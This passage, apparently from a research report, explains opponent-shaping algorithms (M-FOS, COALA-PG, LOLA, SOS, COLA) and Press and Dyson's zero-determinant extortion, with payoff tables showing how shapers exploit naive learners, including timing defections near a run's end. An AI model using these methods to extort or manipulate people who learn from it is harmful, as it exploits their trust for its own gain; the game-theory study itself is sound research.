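3. The learner updates its policy by its own rule, and the shaper's *meta-policy* picks the policy the shaper will use next.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, 100 times in the matrix games and 16 times in the coin game.
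5. The training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total payoff over the run, and a new run begins.

In the long game, the learner's updates are part of how the environment responds to the shaper's moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore find that an early concession increases the shaper's reward many episodes later, without a formula for how the learner learns. Lu and colleagues used either such an algorithm or a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters many meta-policies and keeps the best. Braverman's seller plays the same kind of long game, but people worked out its strategy by hand.

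M-FOS could still see the learner's current policy in the matrix games and had to rely on past play only in the coin game. Its longer horizon let it exploit naive learners much more heavily than LOLA had.

The long game also avoids an infinite regress. To correctly anticipate another LOLA agent, a LOLA agent would have to differentiate through an update that already anticipates its own, and so on. Two M-FOS agents instead just learn from their payoffs in the long game. But in that game they are much like two naive learners in the ordinary game, with no guarantee of reaching a good equilibrium. Lu and colleagues addressed this by first training each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents.

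### Credit when the learner updates on many games at once

Meulemans and colleagues kept the game that spans many episodes but merged the meta-policy and the playing policy into one neural network. Its memory carries over between episodes, so it can observe how the learner has changed since the start of the run. Their training rule, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), corrects an error in how earlier methods assigned credit.

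A learner that updated after a single game would be learning mostly from noise. In practice it plays a batch of B games in parallel with the shaper and makes one update from all of them. A shaper's action in one game therefore has two effects. It changes the shaper's payoff for the rest of that episode in that game. It also slightly changes the learner's update, and through it the payoffs in all B games from then on. COALA-PG gives each action credit equal to

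(1/B) × (the shaper's remaining payoff in this episode of this game) + (the average, over all B games, of its payoffs in later episodes)

The rule then makes actions with high credit more likely, summing the adjustments over the B games instead of averaging them. Each action changes the learner's update by only about 1/B, so if the adjustments were averaged, the signal about how actions affect that update would shrink as B grew.

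Suppose B is 16 and cooperating in a given round costs the shaper 1 per game. Suppose also that cooperating in that round of all 16 games would make the learner cooperative enough to bring the shaper 5 more per game in later episodes, so cooperating is worthwhile. One game's share of the later gain is 5/16, or about 0.31. COALA-PG compares this with a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, and correctly favours cooperation. The M-FOS rule does not divide the current episode's reward by B, so it compares 0.31 with 1 and favours defection. Treating each game as separate leads to the same mistake, since the later gain in that game is also only 0.31.

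The experiments matched this reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues tested all three rules on their mixed groups in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same network, 16 parallel games, and runs of 20 ten-round episodes. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only under COALA-PG and fell into mutual defection under the other two rules. They had to reconstruct the M-FOS rule from its published code, and they note that M-FOS did reach cooperation in its original prisoner's dilemma experiments, which used exact payoffs and very simple policies. The result therefore counts against how M-FOS learns from samples, but not against the idea of a long game.

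### Why COALA-PG needs no higher derivatives

LOLA treats the learner's step as a fixed function of x and differentiates through it, which requires the second derivative ∂²V₂/∂x∂y. LOLA therefore needs a model of the learner's payoffs and learning rule, and estimates of second derivatives from sampled play tend to be noisy.

Meulemans and colleagues treat the learner's step as random because it depends on which games happen to occur. x affects how likely each batch of games is, but a given batch produces the same update whatever x is. To improve, the shaper therefore only has to make the actions that preceded high later payoffs more likely, and it doesn't need the derivative of the learning rule. In the same way, a robot can learn to throw a ball by trial and error without differentiating the equations of flight.

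COALA-PG's update becomes nearly the same as that of a later version of LOLA if its policy takes only the current episode as input and the simulated learners start from the other agent's current policy. COALA-PG still differs in allowing for randomness in the learner's steps and in counting payoffs over the whole run, whereas LOLA counts only the payoff after the last anticipated step. Meulemans and colleagues don't claim that COALA-PG is always better. LOLA's derivatives carry more detailed information when its model of the learner is accurate, but they can do harm when it isn't.

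COALA-PG doesn't require access to the learner's parameters, but it needs a lot of experience, and the shaper must watch many learners learn from the beginning. In the prisoner's dilemma, each training iteration covered 128 batches of games, or about 410,000 rounds. A shaper facing a single real customer or rival would get only one run, so it would have to practise beforehand on simulated learners that resemble the real one.

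### Other variants

Other researchers kept LOLA's general aim but changed how the shaper models the learner's response. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA's results depend on how a policy is parameterised. Two neural networks can behave identically but have different weights, and LOLA may update them to very different policies. When they re-expressed the five-number policies of the prisoner's dilemma in other coordinates, LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. Their method, POLA, limits how far each update changes an agent's behaviour instead of its parameters, and it assumes that the other agent updates in the same way. With networks that had access to the full game history, LOLA agents often learned to defect, while POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and still defected against an agent that always defected.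 The exact POLA update is usually too hard to compute, and the approximations need many simulated games.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the other agent chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. The shaper can therefore influence the other agent by changing those returns, without simulating its learning updates. For instance, if the shaper defects more after the other agent defects, defecting becomes worth less to the other agent, which then defects less. LOQA took two hours to train on the coin game, compared with eight for POLA on the same type of chip.

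Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the shaping term to a product of *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent could otherwise expect in that situation. To its own advantage from an action, the agent adds

β × γ × (discounted sum of its own past advantages) × (the other agent's advantage from the current moves)

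where β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. If the agent has done well so far, it becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the other. If it has done badly, it becomes more likely to take actions that hurt the other. The other agent's payoff now appears openly in the formula, but only as something to reward or punish with. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under a restrictive assumption about how the learner's policy is parameterised, and that LOQA's matches theirs up to a scaling factor. They also prove that the term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it gives two agents that always defect no push toward cooperation.

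Because Advantage Alignment only modifies the advantage, it fits into standard training algorithms and has spread to larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, in which each agent adds up the products for all the other agents.

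## How a shaper extorts a naive learner

A shaper can take most of the gains from cooperation without adapting to the learner. It follows one fixed rule for responding to the previous round, and the learner discovers by trial and error that cooperating increases its own reward. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio between the two players' long-run gains, whatever the other player does.

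Press found these strategies by accident. In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a set of comments on the website Edge, he recalls that his computer search crashed whenever one player's strategy left the other unable to affect their own score, which the program was not written to handle. Dyson sent him the general result a day later.

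### Building the strategy

Each round's outcome is written as two moves, the shaper's first, so CD means that the shaper cooperated and the learner defected. The shaper's strategy is a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. To make its payoff three times the learner's (an extortion factor χ of 3), the shaper starts from the rule "repeat your own last move" and adjusts each probability in proportion to its own payoff in that outcome minus three times the learner's.

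| Previous round | Repeat own last move | Shaper's payoff − 3 × learner's payoff | Adjustment (× 0.1) | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| CD | 1 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| DC | 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can check that this works by counting the shaper's acts of cooperation in two ways. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD over a long game. The shaper cooperates in a share a + b of the rounds. But each of its moves after the first is also a response to the round before, so the same share must equal 0.8a + 0.3b + 0.5c. Setting the two equal gives

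−0.2a − 0.7b + 0.5c = 0

The shaper's average payoff is V₁ = a − b + 2c and the learner's is V₂ = a + 2b − c, so

V₁ − 3V₂ = −2a − 7b + 5c

This is ten times the left-hand side of the first equation, so it is also zero, and V₁ = 3V₂.

Press and Dyson reached the result by a longer route. They wrote a weighted combination of the two payoffs as a determinant, which is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on the shaper's strategy, and the shaper can choose a strategy that makes the determinant zero. Such strategies are called *zero-determinant*.

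The multiplier φ, set to 0.1 in the table, affects how sharply the shaper reacts but not the ratio. It must be above 0 and at most 1/7, because a larger value would make the probability of cooperating after CD negative. At 1/7, the shaper cooperates with probability 5/7 after the learner has cooperated and never after it has defected. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/3, the same formula gives tit-for-tat, which is therefore the fair member of the family.

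The counting argument holds however the learner chooses its moves. Press and Dyson prove separately that a learner can't escape by remembering more of the past than the shaper does, or by changing its strategy as often as every move.

### Why the learner still cooperates

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the shaper cooperates in a share x of rounds and the learner in a share y, the shaper earns 2y − x and the learner earns 2x − y. For the shaper to earn three times as much as the learner, x must equal 5y/7. The shaper therefore cooperates five times for every seven times the learner does, whatever pattern the learner follows.

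| Learner's behaviour | Learner cooperates | Shaper cooperates | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 71% | 9/7 | 3/7 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 50% | 36% | 9/14 | 3/14 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 0% in the long run | 0% in the long run | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% in the long run | 0 | 0 |

Each time the learner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 10/7 on average, a net gain of 3/7. So its best response is to always cooperate, even though the shaper gains three times as much from it. In the long run the learner can't do worse than under mutual defection, because its payoff is 3y/7 and y can't be negative. Over a few rounds it can do worse, because the shaper never cooperates after mutual defection, so the learner has to accept −1 to restart cooperation.

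That restart matters because naive learners tend toward defection. Press and Dyson calculated what a learner that always defects would gain by changing. At that point, only its probability of cooperating after mutual defection affects its payoff, and raising that probability increases the payoff at a rate of 3/7 in this table. But if a lone cooperator lost 3 instead of 1, the first attempts at cooperation would lower the learner's average payoff, and it would keep defecting.

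They also simulated a learner that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own payoff against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5. They varied how easily the learner could change each of its probabilities across ten runs, and the extortioner reached its maximum score in all ten. It scored 3.94 and the learner 1.59, where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation 3. They had no proof that every learner of this kind brings the extortioner to its maximum, but none of their many other runs got stuck before reaching it.

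The amount a shaper can gain through extortion is limited. Against a learner that always cooperates, the shaper earns 3χ/(1 + 2χ) and the learner earns 3/(1 + 2χ). Raising χ from 3 to 10 increases the shaper's payoff by only 1/7, from 9/7 to 10/7, while the learner's falls from 3/7 to 1/7. As χ grows without bound, the shaper's payoff approaches 1.5 and the learner's approaches 0. With a payoff of 0, the learner has no reason to cooperate.

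Extortion also needs an opponent that adapts. Against tit-for-tat, which doesn't learn, the extortioner ends up in mutual defection and earns nothing. Press and Dyson's opponent is what this report calls a naive learner. They called it "evolutionary", but Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, objected in the Edge comments that populations evolve, while this opponent is an individual that adapts.

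Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used this point to dispute press coverage claiming that extortion had displaced tit-for-tat as the top strategy. He cited a tournament of about 20 strategies run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. Their extortioner, with χ = 2, came second in the number of opponents it outscored but second to last in total points.

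### Teaching cooperation, then harvesting it

A fixed extortioner needs no information about the learner, and Press and Dyson suggest that a player facing someone who only adapts should set the strategy and "go to lunch". They also describe a more active approach, using zero-determinant strategies that fix the other player's payoff. For example, a shaper that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 after CC, CD, DC and DD gives the learner exactly 0.5 per round whatever the learner does. By moving slowly between such strategies, the shaper could reward the learner for any chosen behaviour, such as an arbitrary property of the learner's last 1,000 moves. The learner's payoff would still lie between 0 and 1.

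To push the learner's payoff below 0, a shaper has to exploit the delay in its learning. The simplified learner cooperates with the same probability in every round and revises that probability after each long game. Suppose each revision raises the probability by 0.2 if the shaper has just played tit-for-tat and lowers it by 0.2 if the shaper has just defected throughout. The shaper alternates between the two strategies.

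| Shaper's strategy in this game | Learner cooperates | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always defect | 80% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Average | 70% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The learner always responds to the previous game, so it cooperates more in the games in which the shaper punishes cooperation, having just played one in which cooperation was rewarded. Each revision improves the learner's score against the strategy it has just faced, but it would score higher by always defecting.

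In this example the learner's loss is half the size of its step, so smaller steps would protect it from the alternating shaper. But a slow learner is also slow to leave a bad deal, and a shaper can exploit this if it knows when the interaction will end. Suppose the learner moves in steps of 0.1 and has reached full cooperation. If the shaper defects throughout the last five games, the learner's cooperation falls only from 100% to 60% over those games. The learner averages −0.8 and the shaper averages 1.6. Braverman's seller follows the same plan, and an employer writing a contract for a worker who learns can do so too.

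A shaper is therefore most dangerous to the learner when it changes its strategy at the right moments, which requires some idea of how quickly the learner adapts. Algorithms such as M-FOS and COALA-PG learn this by practising on many simulated learners.

### M-FOS against naive learners and LOLA

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues trained one version of M-FOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with a genetic algorithm. They repeated each experiment ten times. They report the better version for each opponent in their main results and both versions in an appendix. Their payoffs are −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. The table below adds 2 to each payoff. In each pair, the first payoff is for the agent named in the column.

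| Opponent | M-FOS (PPO) | M-FOS (genetic algorithm) | LOLA | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49, −0.14 | 1.26, 0.31 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| LOLA | 0.97, 0.98 | 1.27, −0.09 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.48, 0.70 |

Against the PPO version, the naive learner earned −0.14, less than it would have earned by always defecting and 0.62 less than it earned with LOLA. The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. A fixed extortioner has to cooperate more than half as often as its victim, or the victim stops gaining from cooperation.

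The version trained with a genetic algorithm also took the larger share but left the naive learner with 0.31, far more than the learner would have earned with another naive learner. Against LOLA the pattern reversed, with the genetic algorithm pushing LOLA below the mutual-defection payoff and PPO settling close to mutual cooperation. These results are good evidence that a long-horizon shaper can harm a learner in this game, but not that it usually will, because changing only the optimiser changed who gained.

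Lu and colleagues examined how M-FOS pushed a naive learner's payoff below 0. M-FOS began with something like tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, which made the learner's policy oscillate. The researchers suspected that the learner did badly because one update was too little to find the best response.

To test this, they replaced the naive learner with one that could see M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps against it before playing. M-FOS no longer had a delay to exploit, and it turned to extortion. It averaged 1.29, about what a fixed extortioner with χ = 3 would earn from a learner that always cooperates. The two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line, as under a zero-determinant strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes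 the learned policy as answering defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation most of the time.

Matching pennies gives further evidence for the role of delay, because no fixed strategy in that game can beat a player that responds optimally. M-FOS nevertheless won 0.20 per round from the naive learner by leading the learner's policy around in a cycle, while a LOLA agent moved to the equilibrium and won almost nothing.

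In the coin game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a neural network trained with PPO, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. M-FOS still made the learner more likely to pick up coins of its own colour, which is the cooperative choice, but did not show the same restraint itself.

LOLA was harder to exploit in chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1 (on the original payoff scale). LOLA usually committed to going straight after a single update, so M-FOS, which had to begin with a random policy, gained little from planning over 100 updates. M-FOS averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

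### COALA-PG against naive learners

Using five-probability policies and exact payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues found that even agents that start as pure defectors learn to extort naive learners, although two naive learners would stay at mutual defection. To explain the difference, they looked for changes that would benefit a pure defector that sometimes meets naive learners, and found only one, which is to cooperate some of the time after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated. This occasional cooperation, the 0.5 in the DC row of the first table, makes a learner's early attempts at cooperation worthwhile.

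The researchers then compared the learned policies with Press and Dyson's formula. Over 64 runs, they searched for the values of χ and φ that best fit each policy, and the formula fit the learned policies much better than random ones. They didn't expect an exact match, because their agents maximised payoffs over the learner's whole training, whereas Press and Dyson's theory concerns the long run against a strategy that never changes.

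A separate experiment confirmed that a frozen policy can extort a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues trained a later version of LOLA to look 20 learning steps ahead, then froze its policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, as in Press and Dyson's simulation.

With neural networks and sampled play, the COALA-PG agents also timed their defections. They rarely defected at first, and the learners became cooperative. Toward the end of the run, the agents defected more and exploited that cooperation. An agent trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning and earned less. The COALA-PG agents could in principle use their memory of earlier episodes to tell how near the end was, while the naive learners remembered only the current game. The experiment used five random seeds and runs of a fixed length, so it gives little evidence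 of how such an agent would behave if it didn't know when the interaction would end.

Meulemans and colleagues expect that COALA-PG agents would also extort LOLA agents, though they did not run the experiment. A LOLA agent learns during a single run, whereas a COALA-PG agent trains over many runs against fresh opponents. LOLA would therefore be in much the same position as a naive learner, even though it anticipates its opponent's next update.

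An agent can be extorted even while its network's parameters stay fixed, if it adapts to what has happened so far in an interaction. This kind of adaptation is called *in-context learning*. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a varied pool of simple opponents learned to respond to each opponent within an episode. Other agents could then extort them by shaping those responses.

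### More cleaning and more apples

In CleanUp-lite, a game in which players pick apples and clean a river, naive learners cleaned more than the COALA-PG agents that shaped them, but earned more than learners paired with rival agents. A learner can therefore do worse than the agent shaping it and still do better than learners in other pairs.

Under the game's rules, the number of patches of dirt in the river determines how often a new apple appears. With no dirt, an apple appears at every step as long as there is room for it. With one patch the chance is two thirds, with two it is one third, and with three or more no new apples appear. New dirt appears with a probability of 0.35 per step, so someone has to keep cleaning.

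Suppose, for illustration, that shaping cuts the average number of dirt patches from two to one while the learner's share of the apples falls from 50% to 40%. New apples then appear twice as fast, and the learner's harvest rises from about 0.17 to 0.27 per step. The shaper's harvest rises by more, from 0.17 to 0.40.

It also helped that learners zapped less when a COALA-PG agent shaped them, because each successful zap stops the other player from picking and cleaning for five steps. These pairs had less pollution and more apples than pairs with the alternative agents. The learner still spent more time cleaning than the COALA-PG agent did, but the gap was smaller than in the other pairs.

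## Why two shapers facing each other can end in cooperation

If two extortioners each enforce a payoff three times the other's, the only payoffs that satisfy both are 0 and 0. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so the pair eventually stops cooperating for good. Yet when Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners and then trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. In their explanation, an extortioner rewards cooperation, so another shaper can earn more by cooperating more, just as a naive learner does.

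### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Training against naive learners moves an agent away from constant defection and teaches it to respond to cooperation with some cooperation. When it meets another agent that responds this way, a more lenient policy gets a higher reward than extortion.

Suppose players A and B both use the extortion strategy with χ = 3 from the previous section. It cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD, where the first letter is the player's own move. The table shows their long-run payoffs as they soften.

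| Change | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both extort | 0 | 0 |
| A cooperates 10% of the time after mutual defection | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| B does the same | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Both cooperate 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, up from 80% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Both always cooperate after mutual cooperation | 1 | 1 |

At each stage, a player raises its own payoff by cooperating more, even if the other player doesn't change, so neither needs to care about the other. When A starts cooperating after mutual defection, A's payoff under B's strategy rises from 0 to 0.09, and B gets three times as much. B then gains slightly by doing the same, because the periods of mutual defection become shorter. In the last step, A's payoff rises from 0.37 to 0.44 if only A always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and B's then rises from 0.53 to 1 if B does so too.

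At this stage, neither agent needs to anticipate the other's learning. In the experiments with five-probability policies, a learning-aware agent plays the same policy in every game of a run, so two such agents see no learning in each other. Meulemans and colleagues therefore had them follow the same ordinary gradient as a naive learner. The shaping happened earlier, when practice against naive learners produced policies that reward cooperation. That earlier practice also explains why M-FOS agents that first trained against naive learners went on to cooperate with each other.

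### What the pool has to contain

An agent can also face both naive learners and other learning-aware agents throughout its training. Its update is then a weighted average of the updates from the two kinds of game. Games with naive learners push its policy from defection toward extortion, and games with learning-aware agents push it from extortion toward cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in this mixed pool with 32 random seeds, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another. Without the naive learners, they kept defecting against one another.

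The second result occurs because no agent visibly learns during a run when the pool contains only learning-aware agents, so there is no learning for the others to shape. The agents are then like naive learners that start from arbitrary policies, and such learners end up defecting.

Mutual defection is unstable in a pool of naive learners and learning-aware agents, because a pure defector gains by sometimes rewarding a naive learner's cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues started agents with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. The agents quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to start cooperating in the opening round, because shaping naive learners gives no reason to do so. They had a reason only once the other learning-aware agents had stopped defecting unconditionally, and they then moved to cooperation rather abruptly.

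Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat drifted away from it because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

The COALA-PG agents cooperated in mixed groups but defected when the researchers removed the naive learners. In the mixed groups, three quarters of each agent's opponents were naive learners, and the rest came from a group of four learning-aware agents. Each agent had to work out from the moves which kind it was facing. Here the naive learners make cooperation possible but get little of the benefit.

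### Why LOLA needs a short look-ahead

Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate even though neither is a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues argue that naive learners still play a role, because each LOLA agent simulates one that starts from its counterpart's current policy.

After one or two learning steps, the imagined learner still behaves much like the real counterpart. If the counterpart extorts, the agent's update contains an incentive to accept its terms as well as an incentive to shape it. After many steps, the imagined learner no longer resembles the counterpart, so only the incentive to shape remains and both agents extort.

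The researchers tested this using a later version of LOLA with exact gradients, over 64 seeds. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but payoffs fell as the look-ahead grew toward 20 steps, because each agent had learned to extort and neither would yield. These agents were not defecting unconditionally, since the 20-step policies were the ones that could extort a new naive learner even when frozen.

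If this account is right, restoring the incentive to yield should restore cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues mixed the plain gradient into the LOLA update, and payoffs improved. They gave the plain gradient no weight with one or two look-ahead steps, 25% with three, 40% with ten and 60% with twenty. This is their most convincing test because it adds back only the missing incentive. The result also means that when two shapers are equally matched, looking further ahead can lower both agents' payoffs.

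### Extortion within a single game

So far the mechanism has needed naive agents that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. Weis and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can fill both roles. The agent learns in context during a game, which leaves it open to shaping like a naive learner, and it learns to shape others through slower weight updates.

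Researchers trained small recurrent networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the other player as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which the researchers developed, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. To choose a move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favors the moves that turn out better. Under both methods, the agents converged on cooperation across ten seeds.

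Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy within the game and settle on the best response to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the response to which the frozen agent adapted. With PPI the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, and with A2C about 1.25.
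3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.

The PPI extortioner earned 0.9, which is less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, so it got a larger share than its opponent but of a smaller total. The A2C agent earned more, but it behaved irregularly, and the researchers suspect that it had found a complicated way to exploit its particular opponent's weaknesses.

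The third step was also less reliable with A2C. The pairs moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the full set-up to see which ones cooperation required. In one test, the agents were told at the start whom they were playing. They received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. In the other test, the agents trained only against another learner. Both changes ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to work out whom they are playing, since an agent can't be shaped if it doesn't adapt during the game.

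These two tests also fit a simpler explanation. Some of the random strategies happen to reciprocate, and an agent that can't tell them apart from other learners may benefit from cooperating for a while to find out. Cooperating gives a higher score in a long game if the opponent is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If both probabilities are random, that happens one time in eight. Revealing identities or removing the fixed strategies takes away this reason to cooperate. The three-step experiment is therefore better evidence for the extortion account than these two tests, though its last step held up reliably only with PPI.

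### How mutual shaping can leave both worse off

Shapers can also damage each other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a game in which LOLA agents do so. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions, and each chooses how hard to pedal, x for the first rider and y for the second. To move smoothly, one has to pedal backward while the other pedals forward, so that x + y is near 0. But both find pedalling forward easier. In payoff form, the first rider gets

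−(x + y)² + 2x

and the second gets the same with 2y in place of 2x. The squared term is what they lose by working against each other.

A naive rider's incentive to pedal harder is 2 − 2(x + y), so two naive riders stop adjusting when x + y = 1. If they pedal equally hard, each gets 0 at that point, but each would get 0.25 at x + y = 0.5.

A LOLA rider sees a further advantage in pedalling harder. Each extra unit of force lowers the other's incentive by 2, so the other's next step is smaller by 2η, where η is the step size. At x + y = 1, each unit the other backs off is worth 2 to the shaper. The shaping term is therefore 4η, and it pushes the rider past the point where a naive rider would stop. The other rider is doing the same. With the version of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues analysed, which also allows for the step the other is about to take, the pair can settle only where

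x + y = (1 − 2η) / (1 − 4η)

| Riders | x + y | Payoff to each, if they pedal equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two naive riders | 1 | 0 |
| Two LOLA riders, η = 0.1 | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Two LOLA riders, η = 0.2 | 3 | −6 |

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. Each rider accelerates because it expects the other to give way. This expectation is correct against a naive rider, which keeps backing off as the LOLA rider presses harder. The LOLA rider's payoff then grows without limit at the other's expense.

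Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1 that changes at every step. The number falls when shaping would push the agent against the direction it would take if it anticipated the other agent's step but did not try to influence that step. It also shrinks toward 0 near any point where neither agent would move without shaping. Two SOS riders therefore stop where naive riders do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA agents did, whereas agents with no shaping term mostly defected.

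SOS solves the problem only if both sides adopt it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) paired LOLA and SOS riders over 100 runs. Two SOS riders did better on average than two LOLA riders, but a LOLA rider exploited an SOS rider. The people choosing the algorithms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma themselves, because LOLA is the better choice whatever the other side picks, yet everyone would be better off if both picked SOS than if both picked LOLA.

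### Would correct beliefs help?

Two LOLA agents each wrongly model the other as naive. A second-order agent corrects that mistake, a third-order agent assumes a second-order counterpart, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what would happen if the assumptions were correct all the way up. They call two update rules consistent if each is the best step given the other's actual step. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' steps from the current policies x and y, consistency requires

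f₁ = η · ∂/∂x [V₁(x, y + f₂)] and f₂ = η · ∂/∂y [V₂(x + f₁, y)]

where f₁ and f₂ themselves depend on x and y.

Raising LOLA's order leads to such a pair only if the process converges, and in the tandem game it may not. Willi and colleagues measured how far each order was from satisfying the equations. With a step size of 0.1, the error fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to about two millionths for sixth-order LOLA. With a step size of 1, it rose from 128 to 131,072. Their method, COLA (Consistent LOLA), instead trains neural networks to output steps that satisfy the equations directly, and its error was close to zero at both step sizes.

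Earlier work had attributed LOLA's failure to stay at good resting points to its inconsistency, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates leave them too. In the tandem game with η at 0.1, the consistency equations have a solution in which the riders settle at x + y = 1.17, where each gets −0.2. Correct beliefs about the other rider remove roughly half of the harm LOLA causes. The rest remains because each rider still profits from making the other back off, even when it knows that the other is trying to do the same.

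Consistency had other benefits. COLA worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents earned nearly the highest possible total without learning tit-for-tat, so it is unclear how they would fare against an agent that tries to exploit them.

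### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

The extortion account depends on policies that respond to the other player. An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates more when its counterpart does, so the counterpart gains by yielding. A rider in the tandem game chooses only a force, which can't depend on what the other rider does. Pedalling harder makes the other rider worse off, but a rider has no way to promise a reward for backing off. When two shapers meet in this game, neither offers the other any gain from moving toward the joint optimum.

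The game of chicken shows that conditional policies are not enough on their own. Hutter's agents played single rounds but could predict each other's moves and respond to the prediction, so they could learn something like tit-for-tat. The agents' own learning step size was 1, and Hutter varied the step size each agent assumed the other would use. In both games, mutual cooperation, which in chicken means both swerving, gave each agent a payoff of 30.

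| Assumed step of the row agent, then of its counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma: row agent's payoff | Chicken: row agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 3, 1 | 29.4 | 33.0 |
| 1, 3 | 29.6 | 9.8 |
| 3, 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over 100 runs, a LOLA agent that assumed a larger step gained no advantage over its counterpart, and two such agents earned almost the full 30. In chicken, also averaged over 100 runs, the LOLA agent that assumed the larger step took most of the gains, but when both assumed it, they averaged well below 30.

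In chicken, a driver shapes the other by committing to go straight, but if both commit, they crash. When Hutter used the simpler first-order formulas for LOLA and SOS and assumed a large learning step for the other agent, agents went straight because they expected the other to swerve. SOS has a safeguard meant to prevent this, which compares its update with one that anticipates the other's step. The safeguard failed because each agent wrongly anticipated that the other would start swerving, and so had no reason to swerve itself.

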